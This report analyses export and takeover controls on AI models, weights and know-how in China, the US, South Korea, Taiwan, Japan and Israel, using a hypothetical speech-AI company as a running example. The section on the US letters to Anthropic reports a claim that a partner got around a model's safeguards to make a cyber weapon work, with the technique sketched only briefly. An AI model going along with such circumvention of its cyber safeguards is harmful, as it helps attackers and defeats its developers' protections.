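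Registration differs from a licence in that the announcement sets no waiting period and describes no procedure for refusing a registration. The registration requirement covers even technologies that the ministries propose to prohibit, so for now the draft alone does not ban their export. MOFCOM says it wants to learn how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against risks. Officials also learn about a planned sale from the registration while they can still use other laws against it, which may be the requirement's main practical effect on company sales.

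### Transferring a model or selling access to it

Many AI companies sell abroad without handing over their models. China's Ministry of Commerce says the export rules depend on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Under the revised catalogue, a company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but not to sell access to it through a website, app, online subscription or application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model.

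Some transfers would qualify for an automatic licence, which officials grant on filing without judging the individual case. These include publishing AI technology as open source and deploying a model on a company's own cloud servers abroad. MOFCOM says companies could "basically" export as soon as they file. Joint research that uses foreign resources and having chips made abroad would also qualify. Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, would need no licence.

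The exemption for services doesn't follow the ministry's own test exactly, because MOFCOM also exempts "lightweight" models that run on a customer's device. Their weights do leave China, since the device stores them. The ministry may consider small versions less risky than the full model, but this means the rules depend partly on what a model can do as well as where its files are.

Suppose a hospital in Brazil pays to send questions to an export-restricted Chinese model running in Shanghai. The questions and answers cross the border but the weights stay in China, so the company needs no export licence. The hospital could still train a smaller model of its own on the answers, so a licensing rule that exempts services protects the model's weights better than its abilities.

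If the hospital wants the model on its own servers, the Chinese company needs a licence to export a copy of the weights. The company might get an automatic licence if it ran the model on its own cloud servers in Brazil, because it would keep control of the files. Rented servers are harder to classify. MOFCOM gives a company's own cloud as an example where risks are "relatively controllable", and a company could argue that well-secured rented servers also qualify.

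The question affects a large amount of computing power. Huxiu cites an estimate that Chinese companies could remotely rent the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips abroad, around three quarters of them in Southeast Asia. New American limits on such rentals, published in November 2026, are likely to reduce that number.

Export controls are also harder to apply when a company trains its model abroad. Huxiu reports that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew 80 terabytes of data on 60 hard drives to a data centre in Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. If a company trains a model on servers abroad, the finished weights do not leave China, because they were never there. But the training code, the data and the engineers' know-how may have come from China, and officials could treat their transfer as an export.

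DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies publicly known to have registered. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said both had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Both activities give foreigners the technology itself, so the exemption for services did not apply. Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's online service without the registration. Token Runner reports that MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day and said it covered some of its models.

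Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the same state-affiliated account said AI companies could continue to commercialise their products "as usual". The companies registered within six days of the announcement, which suggests that registration was not a serious obstacle for well-known developers. They might not get licences as easily under the final catalogue. Open release would qualify for an automatic licence, but letting one foreign customer run a restricted model might require a full review.

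If Tarn were Chinese and sold all its shares to an American company, the service exemption would not apply to the sale, even if all its customers used its model online, because the buyer would gain control of the technology as well as the right to use it. Tarn would have to register the sale now if the draft's entry on voiceprint recognition covers its model. Once the ministries adopt the catalogue, it would need a licence to transfer any of that technology to the buyer. The announcement requires companies to register a change of control during the interim period, but it doesn't say whether a change of control alone will need a licence afterwards.

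These rules can make it easier to give a model to everyone than to sell it to one buyer. A company could get an automatic licence to publish its weights for any foreign company to download, but face a full review if it wanted to license the same weights privately to one foreign company. This makes sense if China wants foreign developers to build on Chinese models but doesn't want a foreign competitor to gain exclusive control of one. It is less suited to preventing misuse, because hackers can download published weights too.

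### Reasons for the controls and objections to them

MOFCOM argues that AI carries risks that other major economies already control, and that criminals or other hostile groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack important computer systems. It calls the draft precise and limited because most entries have technical thresholds and the rules do not cover products made with the technologies. It also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

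The security argument fits the entries on malicious code and defence agents well, but it is weaker for the design of three-dimensional flash memory, which Global Times says the draft would also restrict. Flash memory is a general computer component, so its inclusion fits better with protecting an industrial lead. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, gave Global Times a more openly economic reason, saying regular updates could keep cutting-edge Chinese technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners while other countries restrict China's own research.

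Critics worry that the proposal could hurt Chinese companies' growth abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* notes that it came as developers around the world were turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. Customers who want to run a model on their own servers may choose another supplier if they cannot be sure the next version will get a licence. Gradient Flow, writing before the draft appeared, did not expect open Chinese models to disappear but advised against counting on every future release.

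Before October, *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the American think tank FDD, described a conflict between China's open-source strategy and its concern about what advanced models could do in cyberattacks. The draft resolves much of this conflict in favour of openness by exempting public technology and offering automatic licences for new open releases. It is considerably milder than keeping the most capable models in China, an option discussed in the summer. MOFCOM says it listened to major companies before publishing the draft, and their objections may have contributed to the change.

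The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. By 28 October, when Token Runner checked, the ministries had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue, and the announcement sets no deadline for one. Their previous large revision took a year, from a draft in December 2022 to the final version in December 2023. Han Kun found that the ministries removed more entries in the final version and narrowed or clarified some of the new ones after comments from industry. The 2026 thresholds could change in the same way. Until a final version takes effect, companies have to use the draft to decide whether to register.

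## US export controls on software, model weights and know-how

China's draft makes companies register a change of control, but in the United States, selling a company's shares is not normally an export. The company may still need a licence each time it shows controlled source code to a foreign national, even in its own office. The government had rarely applied these rules to AI software before June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down two of its models worldwide.

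### Classification, licences and deemed exports

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian and dual-use items, including physical goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Software means programs, either as source code or as object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The statute's definition includes information "in tangible or intangible form" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026), so an engineer's spoken explanation can be technology, just as a drawing can.

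An exporter first looks for its item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The exporter then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use, because a listed item may need a licence for one country but not for another. American items that are not on the list belong to a catch-all class called EAR99. They can usually be exported without a licence, except to embargoed countries or for users and uses that the government has restricted.

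According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), export control law affected AI almost entirely through chips until June 2026. A foreign buyer of an American AI company could often transfer the code to its own country without an export licence, and its main worry was CFIUS's investment review.

The deemed-export rule applies these controls inside the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person there counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Foreign persons are, broadly, people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and companies incorporated outside the United States. A release must reveal the technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a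 release, and that merely having potential access to technology is not one. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, which people can run but cannot readily understand.

### A buyer's engineers read the source code

Suppose Tarn is American and an Indian company wants to buy it. Tarn's speaker-recognition code is on the control list and needs a licence for export to India but not to Germany. Its transcription code is not on the list.

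Before the deal closes, the buyer sends two engineers to Tarn's Boston office to inspect the code. One is an Indian citizen, so showing that engineer the speaker-recognition code is a deemed export to India and needs a licence. The other is a German citizen and can read it without one. But if the German engineer then sends the Indian company a detailed technical report, the report may be an export of controlled technology to India. Tarn would also need a licence to put the code in an online data room for staff in Bangalore to read, because that is an ordinary export.

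Tarn can reduce the problem by letting the visitors test the compiled program without seeing its source code. It could also have American specialists inspect the code and tell the buyer about its quality without passing on technical details. Both engineers may read the transcription code, and Tarn can normally send it to Bangalore.

After the sale closes, Tarn is still an American company and needs licences for the same transfers as before. Directors appointed by its Indian owner cannot lawfully order an engineer to send the controlled code to India without a licence, and CFIUS clearance does not replace that licence. If engineers from the two companies start working together, Tarn needs permission that covers their continuing exchanges as well as the first copy of the code.

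The rules also cover Tarn's know-how if it qualifies as controlled technology. Tarn's chief scientist could need a licence to explain over a video call how to build the speaker-recognition system, even without sending a file. The chief scientist could usually teach the buyer's staff about the transcription system without a licence because it is unlisted, so the protection that export licensing provides depends heavily on what the government has put on the list. Other US rules limit some kinds of work that Americans may do for foreign firms.

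### Model weights on the control list

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added model weights to the list. Its AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091 and would have required licences to export many advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. BIS limited the entry to certain "closed-weight" models, whose developers had not published the weights. The entry would not have covered Tarn's small speech model.

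Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the repeal procedure. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

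For 18 months, the list contained a control on weights that officials had promised not to enforce. A cautious foreign buyer of a leading AI company still had to take the control into account, since a later administration might have enforced it. Now that the entry has been removed, Commerce would need another legal basis to stop an American company from sending its weights to a new owner.

The November rule also gave ownership a new role in export control. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. If a Chinese group bought an AI developer in Singapore, the developer would therefore be covered from the day of the sale, even if it moved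 no staff or files. The threshold for computing is 12 million on the official scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, so the rule is more likely to affect a developer of large models than a company like Tarn.

### The letters to Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter on 12 June 2026 that the company needed a licence, until further notice, to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any destination or to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for breaches, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Fable was a version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards Anthropic had added to stop it from carrying out cybersecurity tasks.

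According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not identify a particular use. Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 that afternoon. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government and the company disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed a few minor, already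 known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the restriction on Mythos, so that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure. The restriction on Fable stayed in place. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with the company but reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

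Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access returned on 1 July. After the second letter, Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns. Other developers could not easily learn from the episode how to avoid a similar letter.

The restriction on foreign employees could have been especially damaging had it lasted. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, estimated that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born, and concluded that such a ban would deny most engineers access to their own models. That probably overstates the effect, because foreign-born staff who have become citizens or permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR. But even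 a smaller group could include the people who know how to fix the fault that worries the government, a risk that Rozenshtein also raised.

### The power to write to one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce require a particular company to get a licence for a transaction that previously needed none. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

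Lutnick relied on two legal powers. Under the 2018 Act, Commerce can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under section 744.22 of the EAR, it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for seeing such a risk. The firm knew of no earlier case in which Commerce had used these grounds to require a licence for all foreign persons worldwide.

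Lawyers also questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over some remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

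Commerce could answer that customers can extract some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this is unconvincing because engineers can also reconstruct something like source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The analogy helps Anthropic but is imperfect, since distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a large program. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as an explanation of how to develop a cyber weapon. That could justify restricting dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to argue that the company's filters could not stop them.

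These objections would be less useful to the seller of an AI company. A foreign buyer usually wants the weights themselves, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the actual technology. If Tarn had agreed to a sale and Commerce then sent it a letter, Tarn might need a licence to send its weights abroad or show its source code to the buyer's engineers. Commerce could not use the letter to forbid the purchase of Tarn's shares, but the buyer might then own a company whose technology it could not use in its own products.

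A buyer can negotiate a contractual right to withdraw if such a letter arrives before closing, but this does not protect it from a letter that arrives afterwards. CFIUS works to deadlines and seldom reopens a deal it has cleared, whereas Lutnick's letter had no end date. The letter also came from only one department. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

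Commerce would still have to justify the letter under one of its powers. That would be fairly easy if Tarn's buyer supplied a Chinese intelligence agency. Commerce would struggle to show a risk of military intelligence use if the buyer were Japanese and had no such customers, and a model for transcribing telephone calls may not be essential to national security.

Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable method. BIS could define the technical features that concern it and publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the regular list. Buyers could then check a model before signing. The administration has instead developed a framework for reviewing advanced models. It had not published the framework by October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered.

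### Published code and weights

The EAR do not apply to most software and technology that is already public, which under section 734.7 means that anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. If Tarn put its weights on a public website for anyone to download, a foreign company or one of Tarn's own foreign employees could normally use them without a licence.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption against the June letter, because it had offered Fable so widely. That argument seems weaker than the one about remote access, because Anthropic had let hundreds of millions of people use Fable but had not given them the weights or allowed them to pass on copies.

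Tarn could in theory avoid a licence requirement for its weights by publishing them just before the sale, but its competitors would then get them for free and the buyer would have less reason to pay. Export controls could still cover Tarn's unpublished training code and its engineers' know-how, if these were controlled items.

Under the October draft, a Chinese company would need an automatic licence before publishing a restricted model. The EAR have no general equivalent. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one possible chokepoint, since a large model is of little use to someone who cannot run it.

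Commerce might instead try to stop a company from publishing weights. A letter worded like the one to Anthropic could do this, because a public release would give the model to foreign persons. The company could then argue that the government was restricting its speech.

### Whether code and weights are speech

Most of the precedent comes from two cases about encryption. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials said he needed a licence, and he sued.

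In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled in Bernstein's favour. They reasoned that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, so the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected Snuffle as speech. They found that the licence requirement forced Bernstein to get permission before speaking, and that it gave officials too much discretion with too few procedural limits. The full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government allowed Bernstein to publish before the court could rule. The opinion has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it, according to Lawfare.

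Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on a website, brought a similar case. In 2000 another federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision still stands. But the judges also said that courts must consider what the code does, and that national security could justify some restrictions. They sent the case back to a lower court because the government had meanwhile relaxed its rules.

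The government argued in these cases that encryption code is a working tool as well as a text. Officials said they were controlling the code because it could keep messages secret from American intelligence agencies, regardless of the ideas the programmer wanted to express. The same argument is stronger for model weights, which people download mainly to run. Programmers can learn how Snuffle works by reading its code, but nobody can learn much by reading the 10 billion numbers that make up Tarn's weights.

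A second article in Lawfare argues that language models deserve more protection than ordinary software because they are models of "expressive activity" and have a clear claim to be pure speech themselves. Courts would then allow only narrow restrictions that serve a compelling purpose. Even if a court accepted this argument for a chatbot, Tarn's model would have a weaker claim because it only transcribes speech and identifies the speakers.

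Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June letter on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) describes it as still unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. In earlier cases, courts have required speech licensing systems to have clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. Lutnick's open-ended letter to Anthropic would probably not have met those requirements.

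A company that wants to sell its weights privately has a weaker free-speech argument than one that wants to publish them. Bernstein and Junger wanted anyone to be able to read their code, whereas the seller of an AI company usually promises the buyer that nobody else will get the weights. A court could see a licence requirement for such a sale as a restriction on trade rather than on speech.

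## Approval rules for listed or state-funded technology in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Israel

South Korea, Taiwan and Japan publish lists of technologies that carry special obligations, as China does with its export catalogue. An American AI company, by contrast, may not know that it needs an export licence until it receives a letter from the Commerce Department. Israel attaches obligations to research that the state helped fund, and South Korea considers both whether a technology is listed and whether the state funded it. These obligations stay with the technology when the company is sold, so founders may take them on years before a foreign buyer appears.

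### South Korea's national core technologies

Under the Industrial Technology Protection Act, South Korea's industry minister keeps a list of "national core technologies", which have high economic value or growth potential and whose leak abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. The law aims to keep vital technologies from reaching foreign countries or companies without the government's knowledge, according to CSET's English translation, *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023).

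In South Korea, the owner of a core technology needs the minister's approval before exporting it or accepting a foreign takeover if the state funded the research behind it. Otherwise, the owner only has to file a report, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. Legal 500 says a February 2020 revision of the Act introduced these duties for foreign investors seeking control. Even after the owner files a report, the minister can suspend, prohibit or reverse any export or foreign takeover that involves a core technology.

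Suppose Tarn is Korean, a state grant paid for some of its research, and its speaker recognition is on the list. An American company offers to buy 40 per cent of its shares. The takeover rules normally apply from 50 per cent, but they also cover a smaller stake if it makes the buyer the largest shareholder and gives it dominant influence over management or the choice of executives. Tarn would probably need approval. The rules also cover a buyer that lends Tarn money in return for control over most executive appointments, or that takes over a substantial part of the business.

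Tarn might need approval earlier, when the buyer wants to inspect the technology. Under the ministry's guidelines, a company exports core technology when it lets a foreign company view it in the cloud, so an online data room could require approval. Technical guidance, long-term staff postings, and joint research that in effect shares the technology also count as exports, as does submitting details of the technology as evidence to a foreign court.

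These rules apply only if the technology is listed. The government also certifies "advanced technologies", which qualify for tax benefits. This certification does not itself restrict exports. Exports and foreign takeovers involving a stricter class, "strategic technologies", need approval whether or not the state funded the research. Shin & Kim give semiconductors, displays, batteries, biotechnology, robotics and defence as example sectors. AI software is not among these examples, though a company whose AI controls robots would have reason to check the robotics entries.

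A company that is unsure whether its technology is covered can ask the ministry for a ruling. Since 22 July 2025 the ministry has also been able to tell a company to apply for one, and companies found to hold core technology must register, according to Chambers. One ground for telling a company to apply concerns national research programmes, according to Shin & Kim's note on the new decree. Before this change, a founder who suspected that a product was covered had a reason not to ask, because a ruling could confirm it.

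The same amendments raised the maximum fine for leaking core technology abroad from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (roughly $4.5 million), according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). A company that defies an order to stop or reverse a sale faces a separate penalty of up to 10 million won a day, or 3.65 billion won a year, which the buyer in a $100 million deal might be willing to pay. Strategic technologies carry no daily penalty, even though the rules for them are otherwise stricter.

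On 19 October 2026 the South Korean government announced plans to extend its reviews to foreign takeovers made through Korean companies or organisations, and to the sale or closure of Korean companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to *국가핵심기술 심사대상 해외법인 매각·철수, 외국인 M&A 확대* (주, 2026). An overseas subsidiary may hold technology that Korean officials allowed its parent to send there, and a new owner could use that technology differently. The government also wants damages for stolen technology to cover at least what the victim spent developing it. It planned to introduce a bill that month.

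### Taiwan's list of trade secrets

Technology and staff from Hestia Power, a Taiwanese chip company, moved to a company in China called Shanghai Hestia Power. According to DIGITIMES, the case prompted Taiwan to amend its National Security Act in June 2022, with harsher penalties for stealing trade secrets related to "national core key technologies".

The Act defines these as technologies that would significantly harm national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development if exported to China, Hong Kong, Macau or "external hostile forces" (Taipei Times, 2023). The government listed 22 of them in December 2023, in fields such as defence, space and semiconductors. Its science council announced ten more in autumn 2024, including the design of AI chips (Taipei Times, 2024). They were added on 31 December 2024, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), which describes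 the AI entry as chip design for AI computing. The list reached 42 items in November 2025 (Chuang and Chan, *Taiwan expands list of core national technologies to strengthen trade secret protection*).

In Taiwan, anyone who steals a listed technology for a foreign force faces five to 12 years in prison. Fines range from NT$5 million to NT$100 million, or about $155,000 to $3.1 million (Taipei Times, 2023). Researchers on state-funded core technology projects may also need permission to travel to mainland China.

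These penalties suit theft much better than sales. Suppose Tarn is Taiwanese and designs its own AI chip. An engineer who secretly copies the design for a Chinese rival risks prison, but if Tarn's owners sell the design to a German company, no theft has occurred. Taiwan reviews foreign investment under other laws, so it would examine a sale of the whole company, but perhaps not a sale of the design alone.

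According to Taipei Times (2024), Kim, a former American official, pointed out at a forum in June 2024 that Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires export permits for strategic high-tech "commodities" but does not mention how the government regulates exports of "technologies". On that reading, Tarn might need a permit to ship chips but not to email the files for making them.

### Two kinds of filing in Japan

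In Japan, foreign investors file before buying into sensitive businesses, and companies file before sending certain technologies abroad.

Japan requires foreign investors to notify the government before acquiring any share of an unlisted company in a designated sector, or 1 per cent or more of the voting rights in a listed one (Ministry of Finance, 2024). In Britain, notification is compulsory only above 25 per cent. Japan's threshold for certain investments in listed companies was 10 per cent until 2020 (Debevoise, *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel*, 2026), and some investors are exempt from the 1 per cent threshold.

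The finance minister and the minister for the industry concerned decide on these filings. Amendments promulgated on 5 June 2026 also require them to consult other members of the government, including the prime minister. This joint review is already in force, and most of the other changes will follow within a year, according to *“J-CFIUS” reforms are here* (Asaoka, Shimada and colleagues, 2026).

One of the coming changes in Japan covers the purchase of 50 per cent or more of a foreign company that holds qualifying investments there (Baker McKenzie, 2026). This will make relocation less useful as a way to avoid review. If Tarn's founders moved its parent company to Singapore but kept the engineers in a Japanese subsidiary, a foreign buyer of the parent might have to notify the Japanese government.

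Buyers will also have to include in the notification any promises that address security concerns. A buyer who offered to keep Tarn's weights on Japanese servers, for example, would have to amend the notification or file another before changing that plan, even after the waiting period had ended. The buyer can therefore propose the sale conditions, whereas in Britain a minister would impose them.

Since 30 December 2024, companies have had to report to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) before signing certain contracts to transfer listed technologies abroad. METI's notice covers transfers that accompany investment in a foreign company, contract manufacturing and other business activities.

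The list began with ten technologies and had grown to 19 by January 2026. METI added eight more on 16 August, according to *Japan Adds Permanent Magnets, Perovskite Solar Cells and Six More Items* (Hamamoto, 2026). The additions include capacitors, chipmaking materials, endoscope parts and permanent magnets, but no AI models or software. METI chooses technologies that other countries want and in which Japan is indispensable or has an advantage.

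A Japanese company that plans to have a Vietnamese partner make its capacitors, and to train the partner's engineers, must send METI a one-page report before signing. Officials then discuss the plan with the company, and may share concerns about the partner or suggest changing the terms of the deal or each side's stake. In METI's overview of the scheme, officials acknowledge that a company in financial trouble may be unable to avoid a transfer, and they offer to consider support such as public funding. Few other governments offer such help to a company about to send its technology abroad.

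METI generally aims to decide within 30 days whether to require a licence application. It can require one by issuing an "inform" notice, which works much like the letter Lutnick sent to Anthropic, except that METI hopes to settle most cases by discussion first. The capacitor maker would not have to report the same deal with a German partner, because Germany is one of 27 exempt countries. Licensing deals that involve no direct technical instruction are also exempt. That exemption suits factory technology, which a partner usually needs training to use, but it would suit AI models less well because a buyer can run model weights with little help.

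A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to 500,000 yen (roughly $3,000) or up to six months in prison for those responsible. METI normally starts with guidance and reserves penalties for egregious cases. Exporting technology without a required licence is punished more severely and can lead to seven years in prison. A company may also have to report again later in the same partnership, for example if the capacitor maker gives its Vietnamese partner drawings for a new product. A buyer who expects years of joint work would therefore benefit from describing the whole plan in the first report.

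### The price of moving Israeli know-how

In 2024 Japan's METI also decided that companies receiving subsidies in five sectors, including semiconductors and industrial robots, must guard against technology leaks abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Measures to Maintain International Competitiveness in Advanced Industries*. Israel relies much more heavily on conditions attached to public funding, and it charges companies for moving the funded research abroad.

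The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, gives start-ups grants for research done in Israel and takes no shares. A company that earns revenue from the funded project pays 3 to 5 per cent of its annual revenue as royalties until it has repaid the grant with interest. According to the law firm Goldfarb, the Authority also collects royalties on related services and on products derived from the funded research, so a company still owes royalties after releasing a new version.

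Suppose Tarn is Israeli and has received $2 million in grants. If it earns $5 million a year from its speech model and pays 3 per cent of that in royalties, or $150,000 a year, it would take more than 13 years to repay the grants, even without interest. Tarn will probably still owe most of the money when a foreign buyer makes an offer.

Tarn needs the Authority's approval before it sells the funded know-how abroad, as Barnea Jaffa Lande, another law firm, explain. It must also make a payment based on the grants, the sale price and the research spending, minus any royalties it has already paid. For licences, the Authority takes a share of the revenue equal to the grants divided by the related research spending. Applying the same ratio to a sale gives this estimate:

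payment = (grants ÷ research spending) × sale price − royalties paid

The calculation treats the state as an investor entitled to the same share of the price as the share of the research it funded. Whatever the result, Tarn must pay at least its grants plus interest, minus royalties, and at most six times its grants plus interest. That maximum falls to three times the grants plus interest if the buyer commits to keeping the company's research jobs in Israel for at least three years.

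Tarn has spent $10 million on research, so its $2 million in grants paid for 20 per cent of it. If it sells its know-how for $100 million, the estimate is $20 million. The ordinary cap reduces that to $12 million, and the promise to keep the jobs reduces it to $6 million. The table shows how the payment changes with the sale price, ignoring interest and assuming Tarn has paid no royalties yet.

| Sale price | 20 per cent of the price | Payment without the jobs promise | Payment with the jobs promise |
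|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $20 million | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| $50 million | $10 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| $500 million | $100 million | $12 million | $6 million |

The floor and the cap keep Tarn's payment on a $100 million sale between $2 million and $12 million, whatever the exact formula. On this estimate, a company reaches the ordinary cap when its know-how sells for six times what it spent on research, however large its grants were. Most sales seem to fall well short of that. The Authority reports that the median start-up moving know-how abroad between 2005 and 2024 repaid less than 1.5 times its grants, which for Tarn would be under $3 million.

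The jobs promise is worth $6 million in the $100 million sale. If Tarn has 20 research jobs, that is $100,000 per job in each of the three years. A buyer that could save $40,000 a year per engineer by moving the work abroad would do better to keep the team in Israel for at least those three years.

A buyer can pay less by leaving the know-how under Israeli ownership. If the Authority approves, a multinational may license funded know-how to its own companies abroad. It then pays 5 per cent of the funded company's licence revenue, up to 1.5 times the grants plus interest. For Tarn the limit would be $3 million. A foreign group could therefore buy Tarn's shares and use the model worldwide for a quarter of the maximum price of moving the know-how. The Israeli company would remain the legal owner, but copies of the weights would be abroad.

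Tarn could also license the model non-exclusively to outside companies. It would pay the Authority 20 per cent of the licence revenue, up to a total of $12 million plus interest. According to the law firm FBC, the Authority had no power to approve a licence abroad as such until the rules changed, so a company that wanted only to license its technology had to apply to transfer it and pay the amount due for a transfer. FBC describes that amount under the old rules as immediate repayment of the grants plus an exit payment, whereas the Authority's current guide gives a single total with one cap.

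### What a founder would do under each system

A possible veto affects a Korean founder long before any sale. Suppose Tarn has a foreign offer of $100 million, a domestic offer of $60 million and a one in four chance that the minister will refuse the foreign sale. If the domestic buyer is willing to wait, the foreign offer is worth about $90 million on average. The expected loss of $10 million is close to Israel's maximum charge of $12 million, but the Korean state receives none of it. If both offers were five times as large, the expected loss would be $50 million, while the Israeli charge would stay at $12 million.

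A Korean founder can reduce this risk by turning down state research money, because a core technology developed without it needs only a report, not approval. This could hurt South Korea, since the founders most confident of attracting foreign buyers would have the strongest reason to refuse public funding. Refusing the money would not help a company with a strategic technology, which needs approval anyway. A founder can also set up the company abroad from the beginning, before there is any listed technology to export.

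Israeli founders face a similar choice about grants, but they can estimate the cost in advance. If Tarn had raised its $2 million by selling 10 per cent of its shares, the investors would have received $10 million from the $100 million sale. The grant costs at most $12 million plus interest, which is much less than the shares would cost in a very large sale. It also costs little if the company fails, because Tarn pays royalties only once it has revenue. The grant should therefore appeal to founders who expect either a huge success or a complete failure.

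The price is a weak defence against a buyer with security motives. An extra $12 million would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service that wanted Tarn's speaker recognition, so Israel would have to refuse approval or use other laws. But a price may work better than a veto for keeping research jobs, because the founder can still sell and the buyer saves money by leaving the team where it is.

Of the four countries' rules, Japan's reporting requirement gives founders the least reason to avoid public money or move abroad. A founder who talks to METI early can change the contract more easily, and may learn something useful about the other party. The small penalty and short form keep the burden light, but they also make officials depend on companies noticing that they have to report. Hamamoto warns that many companies could miss the requirement because it is not part of the usual licence checks.

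These systems also cover different AI companies. In South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, special duties apply to a technology only after officials add it to a list, and the AI entry that Taiwan's science council announced in 2024 covers chips, not software like Tarn's. Israel's rule applied to Tarn's speech model from the day Tarn accepted a grant, without any official deciding that the technology was sensitive. The rule would not apply to a model built entirely with private money, even if that model were far more powerful.

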